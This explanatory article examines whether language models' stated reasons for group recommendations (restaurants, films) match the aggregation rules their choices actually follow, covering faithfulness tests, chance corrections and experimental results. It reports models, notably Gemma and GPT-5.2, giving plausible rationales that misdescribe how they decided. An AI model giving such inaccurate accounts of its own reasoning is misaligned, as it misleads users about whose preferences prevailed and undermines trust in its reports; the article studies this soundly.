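# Mismatch between language models' stated rationales and how they actually combine group preferences

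## How group choices are made and explained

People now ask language models to make choices for groups, such as which film a family should watch, which hotel travellers should book or which restaurant friends should go to. The model usually replies with a choice and a reason for it, for instance that most of the group wanted it or that nobody will be unhappy with it. The reason may describe how the model reached the choice, or it may sound right but have little to do with how the model chose.

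For example, four friends who have dinner together every month, Alex, Anna, Sam and Leo, might ask an assistant to pick one of three restaurants. They give it their ratings of each restaurant, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The assistant picks Restaurant B, giving as its reason that B has the highest total rating.

| | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Restaurant B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
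| Restaurant C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The friends and their ratings come from research on group recommender systems, programs that suggest something to several people together. Barile, Najafian and colleagues took them from earlier work by Tran and colleagues and used them in *Toward Benchmarking Group Explanations* (2021).

### The rules

To turn the twelve numbers into a choice of dinner, a program needs an aggregation rule, which is a fixed procedure for combining several people's ratings or rankings into one group choice. Most such rules come from social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences can be combined into a collective decision. *Algorithms for Group Recommendation* (Felfernig, Atas and colleagues, 2018) lists more than a dozen, of which five matter most here. In the definitions of these rules, r(i, x) is the rating that member i gives to option x, n is the number of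 members, and θ is a threshold that someone has to set in advance.

| Rule | Choose the option x with the largest | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (ADD) | Σᵢ r(i, x) | sum of all members' ratings |
| Average (AVG) | Σᵢ r(i, x) / n | mean rating |
| Least misery (LMS) | minᵢ r(i, x) | lowest rating from any member |
| Most pleasure (MPL) | maxᵢ r(i, x) | highest rating from any member |
| Approval voting (APP) | number of i with r(i, x) ≥ θ | members who rate x at or above θ |

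On the friends' ratings ADD leads to B, LMS to A and MPL to C, so it matters which one the assistant used.

ADD and AVG always give the same ranking when every member has rated every option, because AVG only divides each sum by the number of members. If some ratings are missing, the rankings can differ, because each additional rating increases an option's sum under ADD. APP depends on its threshold and on whether a rating equal to the threshold counts. Felfernig and colleagues count such a rating, while Barile and colleagues count only ratings above the threshold. On a five-point scale with the threshold at 3, a rating of 3 is therefore a vote in favour only under Felfernig and colleagues' definition.

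None of these rules is the correct one. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can have all of a short list of properties most people would want, and each rule in the table can treat some members badly. ADD can leave the same person on the losing side every month if that person's taste is unusual. LMS gives each member something close to a veto, and can settle on a place that nobody hates but nobody much likes. MPL can send four people to a restaurant because one of them loves it, whatever the other three think. Naming the rule in the stated reason is therefore useful as well as polite, because it lets the group see whose interests gave way.

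### "Majority" and "fairness"

Everyday reasons rarely name an exact rule. "Most of you wanted it" could describe several procedures. *Group modeling* (Masthoff, 2004) applies ten strategies to one table, in which three viewers (John, Adam and Mary) rate ten television items, A to J, from 1 to 10. If the majority means first choices, item A wins because John and Mary both give it a 10. If it means head-to-head comparisons, where an item scores for each rival that more viewers rank below it than above it, E wins by beating eight of the other nine and tying with A. If it means approval, and any rating above 5 counts as approval, then D, E, F, H and J tie with three approvals each, while A has only two because Adam gave it a 1. If approval requires a rating above 6, only E and F still have three.

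There is a looser reading still, on which the sentence just means that more than half the group likes the thing. With approval set at ratings above 5, that is true of eight of Masthoff's ten items. A reason that fits eight options out of ten doesn't explain why the group got this one. (To add to the confusion, the recommender literature also has a rule with the name Majority, which looks at the most common rating each option received and chooses the option for which that rating is highest.)

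Masthoff also objects to the results that head-to-head majorities can produce. An item that three viewers rate 10, 1 and 10 beats one they all rate 9, and it isn't obvious that it should, given how much the second viewer dislikes it.

In the recommender literature, the "Fairness" strategy means taking turns. John gets an item he loves, then Adam does, then Mary, and each puts up with the others' picks in between. This suits a monthly dinner but makes little sense for a single evening, and Barile and colleagues left the strategy out of their study for roughly that reason. *Explanations for Groups*, a chapter by Felfernig, Tintarev and colleagues (2018) on how to explain group choices, describes a related scheme that compensates members for past losses. It records the share of past decisions in which each member's preferences won support, then adjusts that member's weight. In the chapter's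 example, one member's share is 0.5 (4 of 8) and the group average is 0.75, so the scheme raises that member's weights by a quarter for the next decision.

Fairness can also mean that everyone ends up about equally satisfied, or at least above some minimum. That requires a way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and who comes out ahead can depend on the measure. Masthoff adds up the ratings of five items that the group might watch and gets 43 for John and 40 for Mary. The highest possible totals for any five items are 47 for John and 41 for Mary. John therefore has the higher total, but Mary has the larger share of her maximum, at 0.98 compared with his 0.91.

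Another meaning is the absence of envy, which means that nobody would rather have another member's share. Economists use this test when people divide things up, such as rooms in a flat. It can't help a group choose a restaurant, because everybody gets the same thing and every option passes. Masthoff mentions a looser kind of jealousy, in which one viewer becomes less satisfied because a sibling is enjoying the programme more, but none of the ten strategies takes it into account.

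### Why older systems could explain themselves

Early group recommenders used rules of this kind. PolyLens, which suggested films to small groups, used least misery, on the theory that a small group is as happy as its least happy member. INTRIGUE suggested sights to groups of tourists using a version of ADD that gave extra weight to children and disabled visitors. MusicFX chose the music for a company gym. It dropped stations that anyone strongly disliked, ranked the rest by a modified average, and drew at random from the top of the list, with better odds for higher-ranked stations.

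For a system like PolyLens, a true explanation is easy to produce because a programmer writes the rule as code. When the code computes an option's score, it also finds the rating that determined the score and the member who gave it. A second piece of code inserts those values into a prewritten sentence. Felfernig and colleagues give examples for each rule. Under LMS, an item has a group score of 2.9 because of the lowest rating, which belongs to user a. Under MPL, it scores 4.8 because of the highest rating, which belongs to user b. *Generating Consensus Explanations for Group Recommendations* (Najafian and Tintarev, 2018) builds its sentences for playlists the same way. Its turn-taking algorithm tracks whose turn it is, so a listener who dislikes the next song can get the explanation, "You made your choice in the previous round, now it's Mary's turn."

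The programmer who writes an explanation template already knows the rule for combining the group's preferences, and anyone who doubts that the explanation matches the procedure can read the code.

The wording of a template can still mislead. The LMS template in the restaurant study tells the friends that nobody has "a real problem" with Restaurant A, although Alex and Anna both gave it 2 out of 5. LMS guarantees only that the lowest rating of A is higher than the lowest rating of B or C, a fact that the longer version of the template does include. A template can also cite something true that made no difference. Felfernig and colleagues imagine a group that wants a camera for under 1,000 when every camera on offer costs less than that. The price limit is a real requirement, but it ruled nothing out, so it cannot be why the group got this camera and not another. A template can also leave something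 out, as one for MusicFX would have if it had mentioned only the average and not the random draw. A careful programmer can find and fix all of these faults by comparing the template with the procedure.

### When one model produces both parts

That comparison is no longer possible with a language model. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, used a set-up typical of how language models are used for this task. Their prompt contained a table of ratings and asked for a reply with two fields, "recommendation" and "explanation". It did not specify an aggregation rule, so a single reply had to include the model's choice, based on a procedure it supplied itself, and its explanation of that procedure.

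In *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025), Lubos, Tran and colleagues proposed that a language model should choose the aggregation strategy itself, to suit the conversation. If the chat history showed that one member had lost out for a long time, the model could switch to a strategy that takes fairness into account. This is appealing because people don't talk in ratings, and a group's past choices can matter to its next one. But the rule may then change from one choice to the next, and the group can only learn which rule was used from what the model writes.

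A language model produces its explanation as it produces any other text, by predicting likely words from the words so far. Those words include the ratings and the choice, so the explanation can be apt and even arithmetically correct. But unlike the template's explanation, it has no direct link to the step that settled the choice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) draws on Sarkar's argument that the model generates the explanation through the same process as the decision, with no access to information about that process. The paper adds that asking for an explanation may itself alter the decision. A given explanation may still be true, but readers no longer have the reason to assume so that the template gave them.

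### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Later work mostly follows these definitions. A faithful rationale for a group choice names what produced that choice.

An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. An assistant that sends the friends to Restaurant C and explains that Alex's 5 was the highest rating may be faithful, but three of the four will think it a terrible reason. An assistant that sends them to B "because most of you like it" will convince nearly everyone, whether or not that was how the model chose. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when much depends on it, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant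 will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. People can report whether an explanation convinces them, which measures plausibility, but to judge its faithfulness they would have to know already how the model worked, and then they wouldn't need the explanation.

Researchers have not settled how to test faithfulness instead. Nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, and the results can vary with the task and the model, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The usual proxy is to change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this suits language models, because deleting a comma can change a model's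 output. Since every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg would ask whether it is faithful enough for its purpose, rather than simply whether it is faithful. That seems right for restaurant choices, where "it had the highest total" is a fair account of a procedure that added up the ratings and broke a tie by list order.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Complaints that a model's reason "doesn't match" its choice run together failures with different causes and different cures.

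The model may misapply the rule it names. For example, it may try to pick the option with the highest total, add the ratings incorrectly, and recommend A, with 12 points, over B, with 13. Anyone who has the ratings can catch this error. Researchers can measure how often it happens if they choose the rule themselves. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) did this in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*. They described one rule in the prompt and computed the right answer with ordinary code.

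Or the model may have used a different rule from the one in its explanation. It recommends A and cites the highest total, but it actually chose A because A has no very low ratings, which is close to least misery. The friends can't distinguish this from the arithmetic slip, because they see the same restaurant and the same explanation. A calculator would fix the slip, but it wouldn't change this choice or correct the friends' wrong idea of how the assistant treats them. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the model's choices over many sets of ratings.

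A reason can also be too vague to test. Waterschoot and colleagues quote explanations that the model recommended "the most popular items" or items that are "well-liked by the group". These explanations don't define popularity or set a threshold for liking, so almost any choice would fit them, and the group learns very little from them.

The hardest case is a choice that fits the stated rule but did not come from it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion another way. Restaurant B has the highest total, but it also has the most approvals and is Anna's favourite, so an assistant that looked only at Anna's ratings would recommend B as well. B is then a rule-consistent choice, one that matches what ADD would pick whether or not the model used ADD. Checking the sum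 cannot show whether the model used ADD, but different ratings might. If Anna had given Restaurant C a 5, B would still have had the highest total, but the assistant that follows Anna would have recommended C.

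## How to test a stated rule against a choice

One reply is not enough to tell whether the assistant added up the friends' ratings or only looked at Anna's. A researcher who controls the ratings can test this by working out in advance which option each aggregation rule would pick, then recording the model's choices over many tables. In the table below, three members rate four options from 0 to 10.

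| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total | Lowest | Highest | Ratings of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

ADD picks D, LMS picks B, MPL picks C, and APP with a threshold of 7 picks A. D is also the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats each of the other options head-to-head, by two members to one.

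### Comparing the claim with the choice

Suppose the model recommends D because it "leaves nobody badly off". The researcher first decides which rule this describes, most naturally least misery, then uses a few lines of code to find the winner under that rule. The winner is B, so the model's choice doesn't match its stated rule. The researcher repeats this over hundreds of tables, counts the matches, and corrects for those that would occur even if the model weren't following the stated rule.

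If the model had cited D's combined rating, its stated rule would have been ADD, which matches the choice. "D has the most support" is harder to translate into a rule. It is true of head-to-head votes but false of APP with a threshold of 7. The sentence also gives no threshold, and the result of APP depends on it. APP picks B at a threshold of 4 and C at 10, while D ties for first at each of the remaining whole numbers from 1 to 9. A researcher who sets the threshold after seeing the choice can make any of the four options fit. Researchers therefore have to fix the translation from phrases to rules before anyone looks at the choices.

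If a model's stated rationale clearly names a rule, a choice that doesn't match the rule is good evidence against the rationale. A match shows only that the choice is consistent with the rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026), an audit of who gets to pick the rule, gives this warning about its own labels.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active after it had written out its reasoning. The researchers then removed the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. High overlap raised the chance of a large fall by only 8% over the base rate. The models were small and the questions came from school mathematics, science and logic, so the 8% figure doesn't carry over to group choices. But agreement between a stated rule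 and a choice is probably also weak evidence that the rule caused the choice.

### Why the rules have to disagree

Suppose a model always uses LMS but always claims ADD. If the two rules pick the same option in 60% of the tables, the model's choices will match its claims 60% of the time, even though every rationale is false. Only conflict profiles, where the rules being compared pick different options, can reveal the mismatch.

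Ordinary data may contain few cases where rules choose different winners. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that voting rules often agree on the winner of a real election, because most elections have a Condorcet winner and the rules often select it. In elections without a strong Condorcet winner, pairs of rules agreed less often, by 27 to 48 percentage points. Those rules use rankings, but rules that use the size of the ratings can disagree even when a Condorcet winner exists, as LMS, MPL and APP all do with D in the table above.

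Researchers can also construct cases in which the rules choose different options. Du drew random ratings for two people and five options, kept 600 tables on which ADD and LMS each had a single winner and the winners differed, and then built another 600 from real film ratings. The design also included tables on which both people had the same favourite, and tables on which their favourites differed but ADD and LMS agreed. These controls are useful because a model might, for example, protect the worst-off member when the members clash but add up the ratings otherwise. A test made up entirely of conflict tables would miss the second behaviour.

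To test which of two rules was used, a profile has to make them pick different options. The worked table separates ADD from LMS, MPL and APP, but not from head-to-head voting, because ADD and head-to-head voting both pick D. If member 3's rating of B rises from 4 to 10, B's total becomes 20 against D's 18, so ADD picks B instead. Members 1 and 2 still prefer D to B, so D still wins every head-to-head vote.

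### Correcting for chance

A simple score takes out the matches that prove nothing:

S = (O − E) / (1 − E)

O is the observed share of choices that match the claimed rule, and E is the share expected if the claim were false or empty. A score of 1 means every choice matches, 0 means the observed share is no higher than E, and a negative score means it is lower.

The score depends heavily on E. With four options and one winner, a model choosing at random matches a quarter of the time, so E is 0.25. That baseline is too low for the model that uses LMS but states ADD, because its 60% match rate would score 0.47. Setting E to 0.60, the rate at which LMS picks the ADD winner, lowers the score to 0, which is correct because the model doesn't use ADD.

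A model that always claims ADD and matches it on 84 of 100 tables would score 0.79 against random choice but 0.60 against LMS. If it matched on all 60 tables where the rules agree, the other 24 matches came from the 40 conflict profiles, and 24 out of 40 is again 0.60. With only 40 cases, the usual margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, so a study with 100 cases may have far too few that bear on the question.

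When the model returns a ranked list instead of one option, researchers often use NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places). It gives credit for good items and more credit when they come near the top:

DCG@10 = Σᵢ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for places i = 1 to 10

Here gᵢ is the credit for the item in place i. Credit counts in full in first place and at about 29% in tenth. Dividing the list's DCG by the DCG of an ideal list gives NDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1.

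A random list can score surprisingly well on this measure. Waterschoot and colleagues scored random lists of ten against the ADD ranking and got averages of 0.67 with 25 items to choose from, 0.52 with 50, and 0.41 with 75. In the simplest version of the measure, where an item earns one point for being in the rule's top ten and the ideal list contains all ten, random lists would average only 0.40, 0.20 and 0.13. The random baseline evidently depends on how the code assigns credit and builds the ideal list, so it has to be computed with the same code as the models' scores.

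Raw NDCG scores are misleading unless they are corrected for what a random list would score. A raw score of 0.80 becomes 0.39 with 25 items but 0.66 with 75. Beating a random list is also weak evidence that a model used a particular rule. An item with a high total tends to have several approvals and few very low ratings, so one list can score well against several rules at once, as the models' lists did in that experiment. A better baseline for telling whether a list came from ADD or LMS is the score that a true LMS list gets against the ADD ranking.

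### Changing the ratings

A stronger test is to change the ratings and check whether the new choice is the one the stated rule requires. This approach comes from work on explanations in general. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a person who reads a model's explanation can predict its answers to related questions, which they called counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Their precision score is the share of such predictions that match the model's answers, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 80% on yes-or-no questions. Explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise.

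Ratings suit this method well, because a named aggregation rule implies an exact prediction and no reader has to guess. Suppose the model picked B and claimed least misery. Raising member 1's rating of B must then change nothing, because B's lowest rating is still 4. Cutting member 3's rating of B from 4 to 2 must move the choice to D, whose lowest rating is 3. (A cut to 3 would only produce a tie.)

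Other procedures also pass these two checks. The next table compares LMS with an assistant that follows only member 3, and with one that scores each option by its average rating plus 1.5 times its lowest rating.

| Change to the ratings of B | LMS | Follows member 3 | Average plus 1.5 × lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | B | B |
| Member 1: 5 to 10 | B | B | B |
| Member 3: 4 to 2 | D | D | D |
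| Member 1: 5 to 2 | D | B | D |
| Members 1 and 2: both 5 to 4 | B | B | D |

Raising a rating of B is a weak check, since B has already won and hardly any sensible rule would reject it for getting a higher rating. Cutting member 3's rating rules out more, but member 3 gives every option its lowest rating, so in this table following member 3 and following LMS lead to the same choice. Cutting member 1's rating to 2 separates them. The last change reduces B's total without changing its lowest rating, which identifies the assistant that uses the total as well as the lowest rating.

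A choice that clearly differs from the claimed rule's prediction on any row counts against that rule. A match rules out only the rules that predicted a different choice, and other rules always remain. This matters little after enough varied changes, because a procedure that picks the LMS winner on every table anyone tries is, for the group's purposes, least misery. But each changed table is a new request, so the test shows how the model tends to decide. More tables cannot show whether the original choice was an exception.

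Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found fairly encouraging evidence that models' explanations are informative under tests of this kind. They asked other models to predict how 18 recent models would answer slightly altered questions, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure is the score S again, the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible, with accuracy without the explanation as the baseline. The explanations delivered between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. For most models tested, though, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were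 swapped.

One swap was enough to expose the mismatch in that case, but Mayne and colleagues warn that changing one thing at a time can miss how factors combine, while careless changes produce cases that make no sense. They drew their altered questions from real records that differed in at most two features. Incoherent cases are less of a problem with ratings, because almost any table of numbers could describe a possible group. A more likely mistake is to include many changes that would not alter the choice under any rule, which lets a model pass by repeating its first answer.

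The choice of changes also affects the result in other settings. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, altered factual questions in several ways, such as swapping "all" for "some", and found that the measured benefit of explanations depended on the kind of alteration and on who made the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, since the stronger judge already predicted well without them. Using a calculator to apply the claimed rule avoids this dependence on the predictor.

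### Working back from choices to a rule

A researcher can also set the rationale aside, infer a rule from the choices alone, and only then look at what the model claimed. Procaccia, Zohar and Rosenschein (2008), in *Automated design of scoring rules by learning from examples*, proved that this is feasible for voting rules that award points by rank, such as three for a first place and two for a second. For ratings, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, used a family of rules with a single dial, the power mean:

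Mₚ(x) = ( Σᵢ r(i, x)ᵖ / n )^(1/p)

At p = 1 the formula gives the average, which is equivalent to ADD on complete ratings. It approaches the lowest rating (LMS) as p falls towards minus infinity, and the highest (MPL) as p rises towards infinity. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which *Optimal Voting* (2026) describes as favouring ratings that are both high and equal. The p that best fits a model's choices therefore shows where the model falls between protecting the worst-off member and pleasing the happiest one.

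A single choice barely narrows down p. In the worked table, D wins for every p from about −1.6 to 2.8, B wins below that range, and C wins above it. A never wins, because approval voting (APP) isn't in the family. A fitting program would still return a value of p for a model that used APP, so the researcher has to check that the fitted rule predicts choices that weren't used to fit it.

Pardeshi and colleagues also worked out how many comparisons such a fit needs. The number grows with the logarithm of the group's size if the members' weights are equal or known, and slightly faster than the group's size if the researcher must also learn the weights. Rules that select several winners are harder to fit. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, found that a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify such a rule,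 but that even deciding whether any rule in their family could have produced a given set of winners is computationally hard.

Two experiments outside group choice have compared an inferred rule with a stated one. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high, and name the attribute that mattered most. From the choices they estimated a weight for each attribute, using a logistic regression:

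logit P(choose option 1) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here d_f is the first option's lead on attribute f. The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems, but the model named the attribute with the largest inferred influence in only 61.0% of cases. Some of these mismatches came from near-ties between attributes. The named and inferred attributes differed 42% of the time when the top attribute was barely ahead of the next, and 11% of the time when it was well ahead.

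They then used the counterfactual test to check which account was closer to the cause. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, removing the inferred attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the named one changed it 36.0% of the time. For a group, the regression could use each member's rating difference as a predictor instead of attributes. Roughly equal weights would be consistent with a claim of ADD, while one large weight would show that the assistant favours one member. The regression would fit LMS badly, because the member whose rating counts can change from option to option.

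Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach for medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They inferred from each model's decisions how much weight it gave a missed illness or a deferred decision relative to a false alarm, and also asked the model directly. For GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, the inferred weights accounted for 82.2% of decisions and the self-reported ones for 24.2%. For Llama 4 Scout, the gap was much smaller, 61.3% versus 54.8%. Part of any such gap comes from the method, because the researchers fitted the inferred weights to the same decisions they then used to evaluate them.

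### Ties, missing ratings and changing answers

When two options tie under the claimed rule, the researcher should count either as correct and raise the chance baseline to match, from a quarter to a half if there are four options. It is simpler to avoid ties, as Du did by requiring a single winner. Waterschoot and colleagues made ties rarer by using ratings from 0 to 100.

Missing ratings cause a bigger problem because they make the rule itself unclear. Suppose member 3 never rated A. A's total is still 15 and ADD still picks D, but A's average rises to 7.5, ahead of D's 6. A's lowest known rating is now 7, so LMS also picks A if it ignores the blank, but picks B if it treats the blank as a zero. The missing rating might also have been a 10, which would have made A the winner under ADD. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) presents groups that look identical on the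 partial votes collected but have different winners under the same rule. In such cases, a tester can use the data to check whether the model followed a stated way of handling blanks, but not whether it chose correctly.

A model's choice can also change when the same prompt is repeated. Du sent identical prompts twice for 250 conflict profiles, and the choice changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.0% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. This has little effect on the basic comparison, as long as the choice and the rationale come from the same reply, but it is a serious problem for counterfactual tests. If one repeat in five changes the choice anyway, a single move from B to D after a rating cut is weak evidence that the cut caused it. The researcher needs to run both the original and the altered table many times and compare the results.

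Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, may not remove the need for repeated runs. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the probabilities behind an OpenAI model's choices varied between runs even at a temperature of 0. The probabilities the model stated when asked also differed from those implied by its choices, so asking it how firmly it prefers B cannot replace repeated runs. The layout of the prompt can matter too. Freedman and Toni presented each problem in four arrangements, three times each, and two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time. The order of options and members should vary, because a model that favours whatever comes first in the table could appear to follow ADD or LMS by accident.

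Noise also increases the number of comparisons needed to infer a rule. If a share ρ of the recorded comparisons are wrong at random, the number that Pardeshi and colleagues require grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 when one comparison in ten is wrong and 4 when one in four is wrong.

### Turning sentences into rules

All of this assumes that the researcher has read the rationale correctly. Waterschoot and colleagues used a program that searched for phrases such as "average" or "user similarity", tolerated small differences in spelling, and checked for negations so that "did not average" wouldn't count as averaging. An explanation could receive several labels. They compared the program's labels with human ones on 100 explanations and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa is the score S applied to two labellers, so 0.76 means that the program and the humans achieved about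 three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance, not that 24% of the labels were wrong.

Giving one explanation several labels makes the test easier to pass. If a rationale mentions both the total and the lowest rating, and the researcher accepts a match with either, two of the four options in the worked table count as correct. A rationale that mentions averages and "diversity" has no computable winner until somebody decides how much weight to give diversity. It is better to set such cases aside and report how many there were, as Chen and colleagues did with questions that an explanation left open. Their human annotators had difficulty even deciding which questions an explanation settles, and their agreement (kappa) was about 0.50 for factual questions and 0.27 for judging which of two replies people would prefer.

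A judge model can detect meaning that keyword matching misses. Du's judge agreed with a human at least 98.5% of the time on 270 responses, with kappas from 0.953 to 1.000. But it mainly recorded whether a model had committed to a recommendation or asked the users a question, which is easier than deciding whether "works for everyone" means least misery. Du also hid the ADD and LMS winners from the judge and used ordinary code for the comparison with the choice. Hiding the winners matters most for vague rationales, because a judge given the winners may read the rule that fits the choice into the sentence.

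Labelling errors don't simply add noise that averages out. Suppose every rationale claims either ADD or LMS, every table is a conflict profile, and the model always picks one of the two winners. If a share a of the labels is right and the true match rate is m, the measured rate is

am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

Labeling errors make consistent and inconsistent models look more alike than they are. If 90% of the labels are right, a model whose rationales always match its choices would appear to match 90% of the time, and one whose rationales never match would appear to match 10% of the time.

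## What models said and chose in a group recommendation experiment

In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot and colleagues compared four language models' explanations with their choices for 1,500 invented groups. Each model recommended ten items to every group and explained how it chose them. The researchers scored the lists against four aggregation rules and sorted the explanations by the procedure each described.

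The closest earlier study is Antonela Tommasel's *Fairness Matters* (2024). According to Waterschoot and colleagues in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Tommasel had three language models recommend films to groups, with and without sensitive facts about the members in the prompt, and compared the results with additive aggregation. The 2025 experiment compared each list with four rules, additive (ADD), least misery (LMS), most pleasure (MPL) and approval voting (APP), because one list can score well against several rules.

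### The task

Each group had four members, and a program randomly generated each member's rating of every item, from 0 to 100. A third of the groups had 25 items to choose from, a third had 50 and a third had 75, so a prompt contained 100, 200 or 300 ratings. Items had numbers instead of names, so the model had no information about an item except its four ratings.

The prompt did not name a rule for combining the group's preferences. It asked for a top ten and an explanation, with an example, "which someone with no knowledge of recommender systems could understand". The reply could contain nothing else, so a model could not write out 75 averages before giving its list. Any averaging had to happen inside the network, where nobody could check it. The order of the list and the explanation may also matter.

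The models were Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo, Gemma 3 and Phi-4. With 8 to 14 billion parameters each, they are small enough to run on a single good computer.

### How close the lists came to each rule

The table gives the average NDCG@10 against ADD and MPL, first as reported and then corrected for chance with the score S, using the random lists as the baseline. Each cell gives the figures for 25, 50 and 75 items.

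| | ADD | ADD, corrected | MPL | MPL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.92, 0.81, 0.77 | 0.76, 0.60, 0.61 | 0.88, 0.73, 0.69 | 0.65, 0.44, 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.89, 0.78, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.54, 0.56 | 0.86, 0.73, 0.66 | 0.59, 0.44, 0.41 |
| Gemma | 0.91, 0.82, 0.72 | 0.73, 0.63, 0.53 | 0.95, 0.84, 0.72 | 0.85, 0.67, 0.52 |
| Phi | 0.91, 0.84, 0.81 | 0.73, 0.67, 0.68 | 0.91, 0.81, 0.78 | 0.74, 0.60, 0.62 |
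| Random list | 0.67, 0.52, 0.41 | 0 | 0.66, 0.52, 0.42 | 0 |

Llama and Mistral came closest to ADD at every size. Phi did too, except at 25 items, where ADD and MPL tied. Gemma came closest to MPL at 25 and 50 items and was equally close to both at 75. With ADD as the only comparison, Gemma's score of 0.91 would have made it look like the other models.

The correction removes much of the apparent decline that comes with more items. Llama, Mistral and Phi decline between 25 and 50 items and then hold steady, and only Gemma keeps declining.

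LMS was the worst match for every model at every size, which is odd if the models were adding up ratings. If four people rated 75 items at random, the ADD top ten would share six or seven items on average with the LMS top ten, and only three or four with the MPL top ten. A true ADD list should therefore look more like LMS than like MPL. The comparison is rough because NDCG doesn't count shared items, but the models' lists matched MPL better than LMS in all twelve cases. Single high ratings probably pulled items up the list. An item that one member rates 98 and the others rate 40, 35 and 30 has a total of 203, so under ADD it should rank below one with ratings of 60, 58, 55 and 52, which total 225. Lists that lean towards MPL wrongly rank the first item higher in some of these cases.

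The scores may also overstate the models' performance. If an item earned one point for being in the rule's top ten, and the code built its "ideal" list only from the ten items the model returned, random lists would average about 0.70, 0.52 and 0.41, close to the baselines in the experiment. Under that scoring, a list with only five of the rule's top ten items would get full marks if those five came first. This scoring method is a guess based on three averages, but it is a reason not to read 0.92 as "92% correct".

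### What the explanations claimed

The next table shows the percentage of explanations that mentioned each idea, again for 25, 50 and 75 items. Each figure is based on 500 groups, so the sampling error is under five percentage points. An explanation that mentioned several ideas counts in several rows.

| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 21.4, 40.6, 73.8 | 67.4, 86.4, 78.4 | 74.2, 83.6, 79.2 | 97.2, 98.6, 94.4 |
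| Similarity | 26.2, 43.2, 74.8 | 1.4, 4.8, 0.8 | 4.8, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 |
| Diversity | 14.8, 13.0, 5.6 | 11.2, 35.8, 63.8 | 26.8, 23.2, 26.0 | 28.0, 30.4, 46.2 |
| Undefined popularity | 76.2, 55.8, 23.0 | 24.6, 10.2, 21.6 | 23.8, 15.8, 18.0 | 2.2, 1.4, 6.4 |

ADD and averaging produce the same ranking when the ratings are complete, as Waterschoot and colleagues point out. An explanation that mentions averaging is therefore consistent with a list that matches ADD, although the paper's abstract contrasts the two.

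A model's mentions of averaging indicate very little about whether it actually averages. At 25 items, Llama, Gemma and Phi matched ADD about equally well, at 0.91 or 0.92, with Llama very slightly ahead. Yet averaging appeared in 21.4% of Llama's explanations, 74.2% of Gemma's and 97.2% of Phi's.

Gemma shows the clearest mismatch between the rule a model describes and the rule its lists best match. At 25 items, about three quarters of its explanations described averaging, but its lists scored 0.95 against MPL and 0.91 against ADD, or 0.85 and 0.73 after the correction. These averages nearly rule out the possibility that all the lists with averaging claims were true ADD lists and the remaining quarter produced the lean towards MPL. That quarter would have had to score only 0.65 against ADD, slightly worse than random lists, but lists that follow the highest ratings do much better than random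 against ADD.

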